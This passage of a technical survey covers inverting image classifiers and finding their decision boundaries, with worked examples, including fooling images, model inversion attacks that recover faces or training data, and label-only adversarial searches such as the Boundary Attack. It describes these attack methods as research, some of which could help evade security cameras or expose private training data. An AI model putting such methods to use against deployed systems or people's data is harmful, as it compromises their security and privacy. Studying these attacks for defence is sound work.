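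Pattichis and colleagues allowed up to 30 iterations on two transformers they had adapted to MNIST, ViT-tiny (95.7% validation accuracy) and DINOv3-Base (99.8%). All the images they present, from both methods, score at least 0.9 for the target digit and at most 0.1 for every other digit. The images for the one-layer network look somewhat like digits. Those for the two- and six-layer networks look like noise, and the DINOv3-Base images look even more random than the ViT-tiny ones.

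Pattichis and colleagues conclude that the randomness increases with the complexity of the network, but the search methods may explain part of this pattern. In the one-layer network, each row of the weight matrix is a 784-pixel image belonging to one digit, and the pseudoinverse can only return combinations of these rows, so its results should bear some resemblance to digits. The transformer searches start from noise, some of which may remain in the result. The comparison also relies on visual impressions, and the paper does not report how often runs failed. The scores are firmer evidence because a forward pass confirms them.

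### Does the backward method find every solution?

The backward method cannot generate "all possible input images" with the prescribed probabilities, although Pattichis and colleagues say it does. The first reason is that adding the same constant to every logit leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged, but step 1 always chooses the logits whose average is zero. For a 784-pixel digit classifier, the method therefore normally searches only a 774-dimensional slice of a 775-dimensional preimage. In the example network, this slice is empty for a tie, because a tie requires both logits to be 2.

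Truncating the singular values removes further solutions. Suppose a layer multiplies its first input by 10 and its second by 0.05, and the required output is (10, 0.1). The only solution is (1, 2). The ratio of the singular values is 200, so the method replaces the smaller one with zero and returns (1, 0). This produces (10, 0), which is close to the required output, but the second input is off by 2. The layer has no null space, so step 4 cannot supply the missing value.

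SELU's floor of −1.76 restricts the choice of null-space vector, as the limit |t| ≤ 1 does in the example network. If a vector pushes a hidden value below the floor, the run fails, although a different vector might have worked. The amount of noise also affects how much of the segment is sampled. If t comes from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.1, 99.7% of the samples lie between −0.3 and 0.3, so very few fall near the ends.

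Varying the softmax constant and sampling the null space more widely would improve coverage, and Pattichis and colleagues plan to handle ReLUs with linear programming. Their more modest claim, that the new methods cover more of the preimage than earlier ones, is plausible because an earlier method by two of them started from training images and returned images close to those.

### Solving for all layers together

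Backward inversion settles the hidden values of one layer before it computes those of the layer below, so a single unreachable value can end the run. Lifted inversion treats the input and all the hidden values as unknowns and adjusts them together. Wang and Benning (2023), in *A lifted Bregman formulation for the inversion of deep neural networks*, minimize

Σ B(uₗ, Wₗuₗ₋₁ + bₗ) + ρR(x).

Here u₀ is the input x, the last u is the target output, and the others are the unknown hidden values. R is a prior with weight ρ. The penalty B measures how far each layer's values are from what the layer would compute, and is zero when they agree. For a ReLU with input z and proposed output u ≥ 0,

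B(u, z) = ½u² − uz + ½ReLU(z)².

For positive z, B equals the ordinary squared error ½(u − z)². For negative z, the squared error stays at ½u² as z changes, so gradient inversion stalls when the units are off. B is instead ½u² + u|z| for negative z, which decreases as z rises towards zero, so the search can switch the unit back on.

In the example network, gradient inversion stalls at (−1, 0.3). Lifted inversion without a prior can alternate between finding the best hidden values for the current input and the best input for those hidden values. From that point, the first hidden values are about (0.63, 0.03), a compromise between the zeros that the first layer outputs and the required sum of 2. The best input for these values is (0.33, 0.3), which is in the right quarter. Further rounds raise x1 to 0.78, then 0.93, and the search converges to the boundary point (1, 0.3). But from (−5, 0) the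 best hidden values are (0, 0), so the input does not move and F remains 2.

Such stalls cannot occur in a network with a single layer, because the problem is then convex. For this case Wang and Benning proved that the result converges to a true solution as the error in the target output goes to zero, provided ρ shrinks at a suitable rate. Let the prior be half the squared length of x, let x* be the true solution with the smallest value of this prior, and let the error be such that B is at most δ² at x*. For a ReLU layer, their estimate with ρ = √2 δ/‖v‖ then gives

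‖x − x*‖² ≤ 2√2 ‖v‖ δ,

where v is a vector with Wᵀv = x*. Reducing δ to a quarter therefore halves the bound on the distance. The existence of v is an assumption, and it means that x* is a weighted sum of the rows of W and has no null-space component. (Each entry of v must also be no larger in size than the corresponding observed output divided by ρ.) The theorem thus concerns the solution that the prior prefers, which need not be the input that originally produced the output.

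The guarantee extends to deeper networks if the search proceeds layer by layer and the error at every hidden layer has a known bound, which Wang and Benning call a rather unrealistic assumption. *A Unified Framework for Lifted Training and Inversion Approaches* (2025) still lists a convergence theory for the joint search as an open problem.

The same chapter tests the joint search on a three-layer encoder that compresses MNIST images from 784 pixels to 392 numbers. With total variation as the prior, the search recovered the digits even after noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 was added to these numbers. The chapter describes such reconstructions as visually better than those of a trained decoder, though the weight of the prior was also chosen by visual quality. The results were less accurate when the encoder had less training. This success does not carry over to classifier outputs, because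 ten logits contain far less information about an image than 392 numbers do.

### Networks that are invertible by design

Another option is to build the network so that its layers lose no information. *Decision Explanation and Feature Importance for Invertible Networks* (Zhuang, Dvornek and colleagues, 2019) uses blocks that split their input into halves, a and b, and output b + G(a) and a. To invert a block, one reads a from the output, computes G(a) and subtracts it from the other half to recover b. G need not be invertible. If G is a ReLU, the input (−1, 0.3) becomes (0.3, −1), and the inverse returns (−1, 0.3). The example network, by contrast, gives this point the same logits as the rest of the left quarter.

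Zhuang and colleagues trained a 110-layer network of this kind on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. They reconstructed images from the output of the last block with an ℓ2 error of about 10⁻⁶. Only the final step, which turns the features into logits, discards information. Because that step is linear, the boundary between two classes is flat in feature space. If t is the feature vector of an image, w is the difference between the two classes' weight vectors, and F is the difference between their logits at t, the nearest point on the boundary is t − Fw/‖w‖². Running that point backwards through the blocks gives an image on which the two classes tie.

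On a digit classifier with over 99% accuracy, moving an 8 to its boundary with 3 this way made the left half of the 8 vanish. The resulting image is the nearest boundary image in feature space, but another may be closer in pixels. The logits of the other eight digits also need checking.

For these networks, sampling the null space can reach every solution. Once the logits are fixed, the possible feature vectors are one solution plus any vector in the null space of a single matrix, and each feature vector corresponds to exactly one input. With 3,072 input values and ten classes, this null space has at least 3,062 dimensions. However, the method requires this architecture, so it cannot invert an ordinary classifier.

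### Training a generator to invert a classifier

A generator is a second neural network that learns to turn random numbers into inputs for which the classifier gives a requested output. Training it takes time, but afterwards each new image needs only one forward pass. Suhail, Tang and Sethi (2024), in *Network Inversion and Its Applications*, trained generators for classifiers of handwritten digits, clothing, house numbers and CIFAR-10 photographs.

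The generator receives a latent vector, whose random values vary the image, and a conditioning vector, which specifies the output. To make a conditioning vector, Suhail and colleagues draw one random number per class and apply softmax. The class with the largest entry is the requested label, so (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) and (0.9, 0.05, 0.05) request the same label with different probabilities. Partway through, the generator also receives a square matrix with ones in the row and column of the requested class and zeros elsewhere. The classifier's weights stay fixed while training minimizes a weighted sum of four terms:

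- The KL divergence, Σ P(i) log(P(i)/Q(i)), measures how far the classifier's probabilities Q are from the conditioning vector P.
- The cross-entropy is minus the logarithm of the probability of the requested class.
- The cosine term is the average cosine of the angle between the feature vectors of two generated images. These features come from the last fully connected layers of the classifier.
- The orthogonality term penalizes feature vectors that are not perpendicular to one another or do not have length one.

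The first two terms can have different minima. Suppose the conditioning vector is (0.5, 0.5), a tie, and class A counts as the requested label. The KL divergence is smallest when A has a probability of 0.5, but the cross-entropy keeps falling as that probability rises towards 1. With equal weights, their sum is smallest at 0.75, which corresponds to F = 1.1 in the example network, well short of the boundary. The training loss for a generator intended to produce boundary points should therefore leave out the cross-entropy.

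The other two terms are there to make the images diverse. With cross-entropy alone, the generator suffers mode collapse, as Suhail and Sethi (2025), in *Network Inversion of Convolutional Neural Nets*, note: it finds a few images that work and keeps returning them. Dropout, which randomly switches off units in the generator, adds further variety. (The cosine formula in Suhail, Afroz and Sethi (2025), in *TIE*, averages one minus the cosine, which would reward similar images if minimized as printed.)

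### Why a generator does not cover the preimage

Suhail and colleagues analysed generators with an inversion accuracy above 95%, meaning the classifier assigned the requested label to more than 95% of the generated images. This figure does not measure coverage, since a generator that returned a single correct image for each class would score 100%.

In a two-dimensional plot of the features, the images of each class formed two clusters. Raising the weight of the cosine term produced more clusters. The number of clusters therefore depends on the training objective and does not measure how many separate parts a decision region has.

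The diversity terms also compare images only through the classifier's features. Two images that differ by a vector in the null space of the first layer have identical features, so the terms don't reward the generator for producing both. In the example network, every point in the left quarter has the hidden values (0, 0). If these are the features, each term has the same value for a generator that covers the whole quarter as for one that always returns (−1, 0). The size of the latent vector also limits coverage. With 100 latent numbers, a fixed conditioning vector and no dropout, a generator can reach at most a 100-dimensional part of a preimage that may have more than 770 dimensions.

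The training objective also affects what the images look like. In *Network Inversion for Generating Confidently Classified Counterfeits*, Suhail and Sethi (2025) used conditioning vectors with a single 1 and zeros elsewhere. The resulting images did not resemble the training data, but the classifiers labelled them with near certainty. Suhail, Tang and Sethi obtained images that did resemble the training data by adding terms to the objective for smoothness, valid pixel values, small gradients with respect to the weights, and labels that stay the same under small perturbations. These images became less faithful as the number of training examples grew.

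A generator can miss many inputs that a classifier assigns to the wrong class, even after repeated retraining. In *Network Inversion for Uncertainty-Aware Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Suhail, Shaik and Sethi (2025) gave classifiers an extra "garbage" class that at first contained only random noise. After each pass through the training data, they added the generator's images to this class and continued training. The generated images gradually came to resemble the training data, but the classifier trained on MNIST still assigned 10.5% of clothing images and 19.6% of CIFAR-10 photographs to one of the ten digits, although with less confidence than it had for real digits.

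## What reconstructed inputs reveal about a classifier

Running an inverted input through the network can confirm that the input lies in the decision region, but it does not show what the rest of the region looks like or what data the network was trained on.

Discussions of reconstructed inputs often mix up three things:

- A member of the preimage is any input that produces the given output.
- A typical member of a class is an input that people would put in that class and that resembles what turns up in real data.
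- A training example is one of the particular inputs from which the network learned its weights.

A training example may even lie outside the decision region of its own class, because many classifiers get some of their training data wrong.

Suppose all the example network's training examples of class B lie within 0.5 of (2, 0), where B's softmax value is 0.88. A search that starts at (0.2, 0.6) and keeps raising B's logit moves diagonally up and to the right. By (25, 25.4), B's logit is 50.4 and its softmax value is 1 to twenty decimal places, but the search has never come within 1.6 of (2, 0). The softmax value depends only on F and is calculated without comparing the input with the training data.

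### Unrecognizable images with near-certain labels

Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014), in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, hoped to produce recognizable pictures by searching for images that a classifier labels with high confidence. Their evolutionary algorithm kept the best image found so far for each class. It repeatedly made random changes to one of these images, and the result replaced the current best in any class where it scored higher.

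One version of the search changed the pixels directly, and the other changed a small network that computes each pixel's colour from its position. Such networks tend to produce patterns with symmetry and repetition. People had already used this second method to breed recognizable pictures by hand, so the search could in principle have found some too.

The targets were LeNet, which classifies digits with a 0.94% error rate on MNIST, and AlexNet, which sorts photographs into the 1,000 ImageNet classes with a 42.6% error rate.

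| Classifier | What the search changed | Generations | Median softmax value |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet | pixels | 200 | 99.99% |
| LeNet | pattern network | 200 | 99.99% |
| AlexNet | pixels | 20,000 | 21.59% |
| AlexNet | pattern network | 5,000 | 88.11% |

Most of the images were unrecognizable, although some made sense to a viewer who knew the label. The pixel search on AlexNet had a low median score, but it still found images for 45 classes that scored at least 99%. When Nguyen and colleagues used gradient ascent on ImageNet classes instead, they again got mostly unrecognizable images with a softmax value of 99.99%.

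These fooling images contain some information about the decision rule. The "starfish" has the blue of water and the orange of a starfish, and the "baseball" has red stitching on white. Many images repeat one element. When Nguyen and colleagues removed some of the copies, the score often fell slightly, which suggests that the network responds to parts of objects more than to their arrangement. This test is better evidence than the appearance of the images because it changes one feature and measures the effect.

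Some of what a fooling image reveals applies to only one network. Nguyen and colleagues trained two copies of AlexNet that differed only in their random starting weights. The second copy gave the same label as the first to 64.4% of the fooling images on average, far above the 0.1% expected from guessing among 1,000 classes. But both copies gave a score of at least 99% to only 6.1% of the images. Between AlexNet and GoogLeNet, which has a different architecture, agreement on the label fell to about 20%.

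LeNet could still be fooled after 15 rounds of adding the images to its training data as a separate "fooling" class. For AlexNet, one round cut the median score of newly evolved images from 88.1% to 11.7%. But the retrained network also put 45 of 70 recognizable pictures bred by people into the fooling class. It had learned to detect the style of the pattern network, so its low scores are weak evidence that it would reject other kinds of unnatural images.

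Pattichis and colleagues computed noise-like digits for transformers in 2026, showing that recent classifiers have the same weakness. Suhail and Sethi's counterfeits, which are classified confidently, are fooling images produced by a trained generator. Because the target in their objective is complete certainty, the KL divergence and the cross-entropy are equal, so the two terms no longer conflict.

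No term in the objective pushes the images away from the training data, so their strangeness is a result of the search. But the only evidence that they are strange is a display of generated images for each class of four datasets. Suhail and Sethi do not report how far each counterfeit is from the nearest training image. They confirm that such inputs exist but do not estimate how much of a decision region they fill.

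### Changing the picture without changing the output

An image can also change from one recognizable object to another while the classifier's output stays the same. In *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018) call this an invariance-based adversarial example, in which two inputs have the same output but a person would label them differently. Suppose the correct label were B for every point with x1 < −2 in the example network's plane. The points (−1, 0) and (−3, 0) would then belong to different classes, but the network gives both the logits (2, 0).

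The definition applies to the values in a layer, to the logits or to the label alone. Inputs with the same values in a layer must have the same logits, and inputs with the same logits must have the same label. (The paper prints the second relation backwards.) Changing an image's content while keeping all the logits fixed is therefore a stricter test than keeping only the label fixed.

To run this test, Jacobsen and colleagues built an invertible network, like the ones Zhuang and colleagues used, that outputs as many numbers as it takes in. The first 1,000 numbers are the logits for the ImageNet classes, and the classifier does not use the rest. They joined the logits from one photograph to the unused numbers from another and ran the network backwards. The resulting image has exactly the logits of the first photograph but looks like the second.

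The network's top-1 error on ImageNet was 29.5%, against 28.7% for the standard classifiers VGG19 and 24.7% for ResNet-50, so the result is not due to an unusually poor classifier. An ordinary network has no unused outputs to swap, so for ResNet-152 Jacobsen and colleagues used gradient inversion to match the logits approximately, and could again change the image's content completely.

These images are close to natural photographs, unlike most fooling images. A natural-looking image in the preimage of one class can therefore be a typical example of a different class. This is a problem for anyone who uses a prior to make reconstructions look realistic, because a realistic image may not belong to the class the classifier assigns it.

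Perception researchers use a broader term, metamers, which *MAME* defines as physically different stimuli that a given system processes as equivalent. MAME is a method that searches for metamers with the help of human feedback. In the example network, all points in the left quarter are metamers.

A network can have metamers without being faulty. A digit classifier should give a 7 the same label if it shifts slightly to the left or right, and human vision also discards many differences. It is more useful to compare the differences a network discards with those people discard. *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks* (Feather, Leclerc and colleagues, 2023) made this comparison for vision and hearing, and found that networks treat inputs as equivalent that people do not. A forward pass can show that two inputs are metamers for a network,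 but only tests with people can show whether they are also equivalent to humans.

### Networks whose inversions look natural

A network's training affects what its inversions look like. Adversarial training looks for the small perturbation of each training input that raises the error most, then adjusts the weights to lower the error on the perturbed input. Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations*, compared ResNet-50 networks trained this way with ordinary ones. Both kinds were trained on photographs in nine broad classes, such as dogs, birds and insects. The adversarial perturbations had an ℓ2 size of up to 3.

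Each inversion started from noise or from a photograph other than the target. It adjusted that image, without using a prior, until the image produced nearly the same values as the target in the last layer before the logits. With the ordinary network, the result often still looked like the starting image. With the adversarially trained network, it looked like the target whatever the starting image, even when the target came from a class that was not in the training data.

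A second experiment limited how far the image could move from its starting point. The ordinary network's values came close to those of the target after only a small change to the image. For the adversarially trained network, this was impossible until the permitted change was much larger than 3. This is stronger evidence than the recognizable pictures, because here Engstrom and colleagues were looking for an unrecognizable match near the starting image and failed to find one. (A failed gradient search does not prove that none exists.)

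The recognizable images came at a cost in accuracy.

| Network and data | Accuracy on test images | Accuracy under attack (ℓ2 size 3) |
|---|---|---|
| ordinary, nine classes | 98.0% | 4.7% |
| adversarially trained, nine classes | 92.4% | 81.9% |
| ordinary, full ImageNet | 76.1% | 0.1% |
| adversarially trained, full ImageNet | 57.9% | 35.2% |

Engstrom and colleagues object to using priors in the search because the resulting images then reflect the prior as well as the network. Their method instead introduces the preference through adversarial training, which changes the network itself. The images are then faithful to the adversarially trained network, but they cannot explain the ordinary network, which has different weights and decision regions.

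Recognizable inversions also do not guarantee that the network's labels match people's. Adversarial training trains the network to give the same label to every input within a fixed distance of a training input, but some of those inputs may belong to another class. Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2019) looked for such inputs on MNIST in *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*. They took a digit, found the training image of a different digit that matched it best after shifting, rotating or similar transformations, and changed the original towards that image.

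One version of the attack changed about 26 pixels on average, and another changed any pixel by up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. Forty human judges said the digit had become a different one in 55% of cases for the first version and 21% for the second. On those images, the robust classifiers agreed with the judges less than 58% of the time for the first version and less than 5% for the second. The robust classifiers were more vulnerable to these changes than classifiers without adversarial training.

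The same paper gives a simple example of how this can happen. A classifier first turns every pixel either black or white, with 0.5 as the dividing line. Most small changes do not affect it, but a faint stroke with a brightness of 0.4 disappears completely, even if a person can see that it turns a 1 into a 4. The two groups of experiments used different data and measures of distance, so their results do not conflict. Adversarial training can remove many meaningless matches and also make a network ignore a meaningful change.

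### Reconstructions from inside a network

Inverting a middle layer often returns a picture very close to the original. Later layers may discard most of the detail, so a close reconstruction does not show that the classifier uses all of it. In the invertible network of Jacobsen and colleagues, a second classifier trained only on the numbers the original classifier did not use performed better than the original. Those numbers therefore still held plenty of information about the class.

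Onoo, Nagano and Kamitani (2025), in *Readout Representation*, studied how much a layer's values can change before inversion fails to recover the input. They added noise to the values that 64 photographs produced in several networks, then inverted the noisy values. In the lower layers of VGG19, the reconstructions stayed close to the originals even when the correlation between noisy and original values fell to 0.3. The readout representation of an input is the set of all layer values from which inversion recovers that input.

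An input can be recovered from a middle layer despite noise because many damaged versions of the layer's values lead back to the same input. Suppose a layer copies one number three times, so that the input 1 gives (1, 1, 1). Noise changes this to (1.3, 0.9, 0.8), which no input can produce. The input that comes closest is the average, which is again 1. This kind of redundancy is common in wide early layers but not in a classifier's ten logits, so it does not help determine which of the many inputs that share an output was the original.

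Onoo and colleagues also measured how far the values could move before recovery failed. This distance was larger for correctly classified photographs than for misclassified ones, though the comparison used only eight of each. It was zero in every layer for images of random noise. That could help distinguish noise from photographs, but the image prior in their inversions suppresses fine grain and may have contributed to the result.

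Another recent method, adjoint inversion, needs the original photograph. In *Adjoint Inversion Reveals Holographic Superposition and Destructive Interference in CNN Classifiers*, Shu (2026) runs the photograph forward through the network and selects one channel, a group of units that apply the same filter at different places in the image. The method then maps the channel's values back to pixels using the network's derivatives at that photograph. A small set of trained scaling factors corrects the signal during this backward pass.

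On a similarity scale where 100 means identical, Shu's reconstructions from ResNet-50 scored 41.7 on ImageNet, against 7.5 for Mahendran and Vedaldi's method. The comparison is uneven because the derivatives contain information about the photograph from every layer, while the older method used only the deepest layer's values. Shu trained the scaling factors to reproduce the photograph's pixels rather than the layer's values, so the resulting images indicate what a channel retains but need not belong to the preimage of those values.

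In convolutional networks, the image reconstructed from the channels that raise a class's logit showed the whole scene, and so did the image reconstructed from the channels that lower it. When Shu added the two images, the background largely cancelled out and the object remained. This did not happen in a test with a vision transformer.

Shu then tested whether the images were relevant to the decision. Using a photograph of a Birman cat, Shu ranked the channels by how strongly their images concentrated on the tail. Removing 70% of the channels, starting with the most concentrated, reduced the average probability of "Birman" on test images to 0.61. The average was 0.88 when the least concentrated channels were removed first and 0.83 when channels were removed at random. The ranking therefore identified channels that matter to the decision, although the test covered only one body part of one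 breed.

### What it takes to recover private data

Inverting a published classifier from a label alone does not return the training examples that could expose people in its data. Attacks that recover private information need more than a label, and what they recover depends on what else the attacker knows.

In *Model Inversion Attacks that Exploit Confidence Information and Basic Countermeasures*, Fredrikson, Jha and Ristenpart (2015) attacked face recognition systems in which each class is one person. Given a person's name and access to the classifier's confidence values, they searched for an image that the classifier assigns to that person with high confidence. Some of the images they found were recognizable portraits.

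The attack works because all the training images of a class show the same face, so an image typical of the class reveals what the person looks like. That image need not match any training photograph. In a class such as "dog", which covers thousands of animals, a typical image would not identify any one of them. The attacker must also know which name belongs to which label.

Haim and colleagues (2022), in *Reconstructing Training Data from Trained Neural Networks*, went after the training examples themselves. Their attack uses the weights and a mathematical result about how training sets them. For certain networks with two classes, if training continues long after every example has the right label, the weights θ approach, up to a scale factor, the form

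θ = Σ λᵢ yᵢ ∇f(xᵢ).

Here xᵢ is a training example, yᵢ is its label (+1 or −1), and ∇f(xᵢ) is the gradient of the network's output with respect to the weights. The numbers λᵢ are zero or positive. The attack searches for inputs and values of λ that make the right-hand side equal to the known weights.

This problem has far more equations than inversion from an output. A network with 784 inputs, 1,000 hidden units, one output and no biases has 785,000 weights, each of which gives one equation. Every unknown image adds 784 pixel values and one λ, so there are at least as many equations as unknowns for up to 1,000 images. Fixing the same network's output gives only one equation for 784 pixels. Having enough equations does not guarantee that a search will succeed. Examples with λ = 0 do not appear in the formula, and only examples with the smallest score margin can have a positive λ.

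Suhail and Sethi (2024), in *Network Inversion for Training-Like Data Reconstruction*, note that attacks that reconstruct training data mainly succeeded on fully connected networks with small training sets. For convolutional classifiers, they guide a generator to produce inputs with properties they expect of training examples, such as confident labels that small perturbations don't change.

These properties make it more plausible that an image is a training example, but they do not prove it. For example, the classifier also labels the counterfeits with near certainty. Without a comparison with the actual data, an image from this method can only be called "training-like", the term used in the method's name.

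### Do unnatural inputs matter in practice?

One fair objection to some readings of the evidence is that fooling images show only how a classifier behaves on inputs, such as static, that it may never receive in ordinary use. LeNet's error rate on handwritten digits is still 0.94%, however many unrecognizable images it labels as digits. The impossible flowers in the iris test and the unreadable ZIP-code images don't change those networks' accuracy on real data either.

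The objection that such inputs rarely occur by chance fails where someone can choose the input. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that an intruder could show a security camera a noise pattern in place of a face, and that bystanders might not notice it. A website could use background patterns to mislead an image search engine about its content. The evolutionary search needs only a network's scores, not its weights, and some of its images also work on other networks. For 231 of the 1,000 classes, Nguyen and colleagues found images that scored at least 90% on average across three networks.

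Inputs can also change without an attacker, for instance when the camera or background is different. These changes seldom produce static, so fooling images are weak evidence of how a classifier will handle them. Excessive invariance is more relevant because it shows which features the classifier has failed to use. Jacobsen and colleagues tested this with altered MNIST digits. In the training images, the position of one extra pixel revealed the correct digit. A ResNet made no errors on these images, but its error rate was 73.8% on test images without the extra pixel. In a second version, each digit had its own background texture during training and a random one in the test, and the error rate was 87.8%.

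All the test digits were easy for a person to read. Jacobsen and colleagues attribute the failure to the usual training objective, which does not reward a network for learning the shape of a digit once a single pixel predicts the label. They trained a second classifier to predict the label from the invertible network's unused outputs, and penalized the network whenever the classifier succeeded. This reduced the network's error rate from 57.1% to 34.7% in the pixel test and from 73.7% to 60.0% in the texture test.

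## Finding boundary points from labels alone

Inversion returns inputs that may lie deep inside a decision region, whereas boundary search looks for the region's edge. A searcher who sees only the classifier's labels can locate a boundary point as precisely as they like, estimate which way the boundary faces there, and move along it towards a chosen input. Finding a rough boundary point takes about ten queries, but an early experiment used over a million to look for a boundary point very close to a photograph.

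### Bisection

Bisection starts from two inputs with different labels. It queries the point halfway between them, uses it to replace the endpoint with the same label, and repeats. In the example network, (0.2, 0.6) has label A and (2, 0.6) has label B.

| Query | x1 of the midpoint | Label | Remaining interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 | B | 0.2 to 1.1 |
| 2 | 0.65 | A | 0.65 to 1.1 |
| 3 | 0.875 | A | 0.875 to 1.1 |
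| 4 | 0.9875 | A | 0.9875 to 1.1 |

The search converges to the crossing at x1 = 1. Ten halvings reduce the interval from 1.8 to about 0.0018, and another ten reduce it to less than two millionths. This rate doesn't depend on the number of pixels, because the search runs along a line.

Bisection also works where gradients vanish. Gradient inversion stalls at (−1, 0.3), but bisecting between that point and (2, 0.3) leads to the boundary point (1, 0.3). Because the ends of the interval always have different predicted labels, bisection cannot end where two classes tie but a third class scores higher, as a search for F = 0 can.

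Bisection's weakness is that it finds only one crossing, even if the line has several. Suppose the label along a line from 0 to 1 changes from A to B at 0.3, back to A at 0.4 and to B again at 0.9. The first midpoint, 0.5, has the label A, so the search discards the left half and ends at 0.9. It misses the crossing at 0.3, which is a third as far from the start. Bisection also cannot start if both endpoints have the same label. For example, the points (0, 3) and (0, −3) both belong to class B, although the line between them crosses the boundary at (0, 2) and (0, −2).

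Checking more points along the line makes the search less likely to miss a region. In one experiment in *GuidedRay*, Yuan, Shen and colleagues (2026) queried 200 points on each line to see whether it ever reached a given class. This can still miss a region thinner than the spacing between points.

Bisecting in many directions from one image shows where the boundary lies around it. *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries* (2026) uses this method to measure distances to the boundary from 100 correctly classified test images.

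### Estimating the normal

To find a boundary point closer to a given input, the searcher needs to know which way the boundary faces. The direction perpendicular to it is the normal, and labels are enough to estimate it. Chen, Jordan and Wainwright (2019), in *HopSkipJumpAttack*, submit N probes x + δuᵢ around a boundary point x, where each uᵢ is a random direction of length one and δ is the probe radius. They then compute

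n = (1/N) Σ φᵢ uᵢ,

where φᵢ is +1 if the probe has the label B and −1 if it has the label A. Reversing the probes on the A side makes every vector in the sum point towards the B side. The components along the boundary tend to cancel, and the components across it add up.

At the boundary point (1, 0.6) of the example network, take the four offsets (±0.08, ±0.06), which correspond to a probe radius of 0.1. The two probes with +0.08 have the label B and the two with −0.08 have the label A. Reversing the latter and averaging gives (0.08, 0), which is exactly perpendicular to the vertical segment. (Averaging offsets instead of unit vectors changes only the length of the result.)

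The answer is exact because these probes lie symmetrically about the normal, but a searcher who does not know the normal cannot place them that way. For example, the offsets (0.06, 0.08) and (0.08, −0.06) and their opposites give (0.07, 0.01), which is 8 degrees from the normal. Increasing the number of random probes reduces this error.

A slower method finds the normal without randomness. *Normal Alignment* (2026), which uses boundary points to recover a network's weights, takes a small step along one coordinate and bisects along another to return to the boundary. From (0.8, 1.2), raising x2 by 0.1 moves the crossing to x1 = 0.7, so the boundary runs in the direction (−0.1, 0.1) and its normal is (1, 1). In a ReLU network, where the boundary is made of flat pieces, this is as accurate as the bisections. But it needs a bisection for almost every coordinate. At 20 queries per bisection, a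 colour image with 3,072 values needs about 61,000 queries for one normal.

### Where the estimate goes wrong

If the probe radius is too large, probes can cross parts of the boundary that face a different direction, which makes the estimated normal less accurate. At (1, 0.9), close to a corner of the example network's boundary, probing in the directions (±0.6, ±0.8) with a radius of 0.1 gives the correct normal. With a radius of 1, the probe at (0.4, 1.7) lands beyond the slanted line, so its label is B instead of A. The estimated normal becomes (0.3, 0.4), which is 53 degrees off.

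Chen and colleagues bound this error for smooth boundaries. If the gradient of F changes by at most L per unit of distance, then the angle between the true normal and the average over all possible probes satisfies

cos(angle) ≥ 1 − 9L²δ²d² / (8‖∇F‖²),

where d is the number of input dimensions. The more sharply the gradient changes, the smaller the radius has to be, and doubling the dimension halves the radius that gives the same guarantee. The bound doesn't cover the creases of a ReLU network, where the gradient jumps.

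A small radius can also fail, because bisection stops close to the boundary rather than on it. If the searcher had stopped after the first query above, at (1.1, 0.6), all four probes with a radius of 0.1 would have the label B and their average would be (0, 0). This problem is worse in high dimensions, because a random direction in d dimensions typically has a component of only about 1/√d along the normal. With 3,072 dimensions, a probe of radius 0.1 typically moves only about 0.0018 towards or away from the boundary.

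Chen and colleagues therefore scale both the bisection interval and the probe radius with D, the distance between the original input and the current point. In d dimensions, they bisect until the interval is about D/d^1.5 long and use a probe radius of D/d. A probe then typically moves D/d^1.5 perpendicular to the boundary, which matches the interval length. For 3,072 dimensions, this precision takes only 18 halvings.

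The method also subtracts the average label from every φᵢ before computing the sum. If 90 of 100 probes return B (+1) and 10 return A (−1), the average label is 0.8, so each B probe counts as 0.2 and each A probe as −1.8. This reduces the random error when the point lies slightly to one side of the boundary.

The last source of error is the number of probes, which is usually far smaller than the number of dimensions. Xu, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Improving the Convergence Rate of Ray Search Optimization for Query-Efficient Hard-Label Attacks*, give a formula for the ideal case, in which every label correctly shows the side of a flat boundary and the N probe directions are perpendicular to one another. The expected squared cosine of the angle between the estimate and the normal is then

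(1 + (2/π)(N − 1)) / d.

With 100 probes in 3,072 dimensions, the squared cosine of the angle between the estimated and true normals to the boundary is 0.021, which puts the estimate off by about 82 degrees. For a 299-by-299 colour photograph, the same number of probes gives an error of about 89 degrees, barely better than a random guess. Even with one probe for every dimension, the estimate is still off by about 37 degrees, because each label gives only the sign of one component of the normal, not its size.

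### The Boundary Attack

Brendel and colleagues published the first label-only search that worked on deep networks for photographs. Their Boundary Attack does not estimate a normal. It starts from an input that already has a different label, such as random noise, and walks towards the original image by trial and error:

1. Draw a random step whose length is a fraction δ of the current distance to the original, and adjust it so that the new point is as far from the original as before.
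2. Move the point towards the original by a fraction ε of the distance.
3. Query the result. Keep it if its label still differs from the original's, and otherwise discard it.

If the original is the origin of the example network and the current point is (1.2, 0.9), the distance between them is 1.5. A sideways step to (1.40, 0.53) followed by a 10% move inwards gives (1.26, 0.48), which has the label B, so the search keeps it and the distance falls to 1.35. An equally long step the other way, to (0.9, 1.2), followed by the same move inwards gives (0.81, 1.08), which has the label A, so the search discards it.

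The algorithm adjusts both fractions during the search. On a nearly flat boundary, about half of all sideways steps should keep the label, so the algorithm reduces δ if far fewer do and increases it if half or more do. It also reduces the inward fraction ε when too many moves fail, and the search has converged once ε approaches zero.

Brendel and colleagues compared the result with those of two gradient-based searches, DeepFool and the method of Carlini and Wagner. The changes in the table are medians of the squared change per pixel, and the counts of network evaluations are averages over 20 images.

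| Search | Change, CIFAR-10 | Change, ResNet-50 | Forward passes, ResNet-50 | Gradient passes, ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepFool | 5.8 × 10⁻⁶ | 7.5 × 10⁻⁸ | 7 | 37 |
| Carlini and Wagner | 7.5 × 10⁻⁶ | 2.2 × 10⁻⁷ | 16,000 | 16,000 |
| Boundary Attack | 5.6 × 10⁻⁶ | 1.0 × 10⁻⁷ | 1,200,000 | 0 |

Labels alone were therefore enough to get about as close to the original as gradients did, but they required a huge number of queries. Far fewer queries were enough for a change that people could hardly see. Labels had an advantage on networks trained by defensive distillation, which pushes the probabilities so close to 0 and 1 that their gradients almost vanish. Brendel and colleagues found that a simple gradient search failed on these networks, but the Boundary Attack still found small changes.

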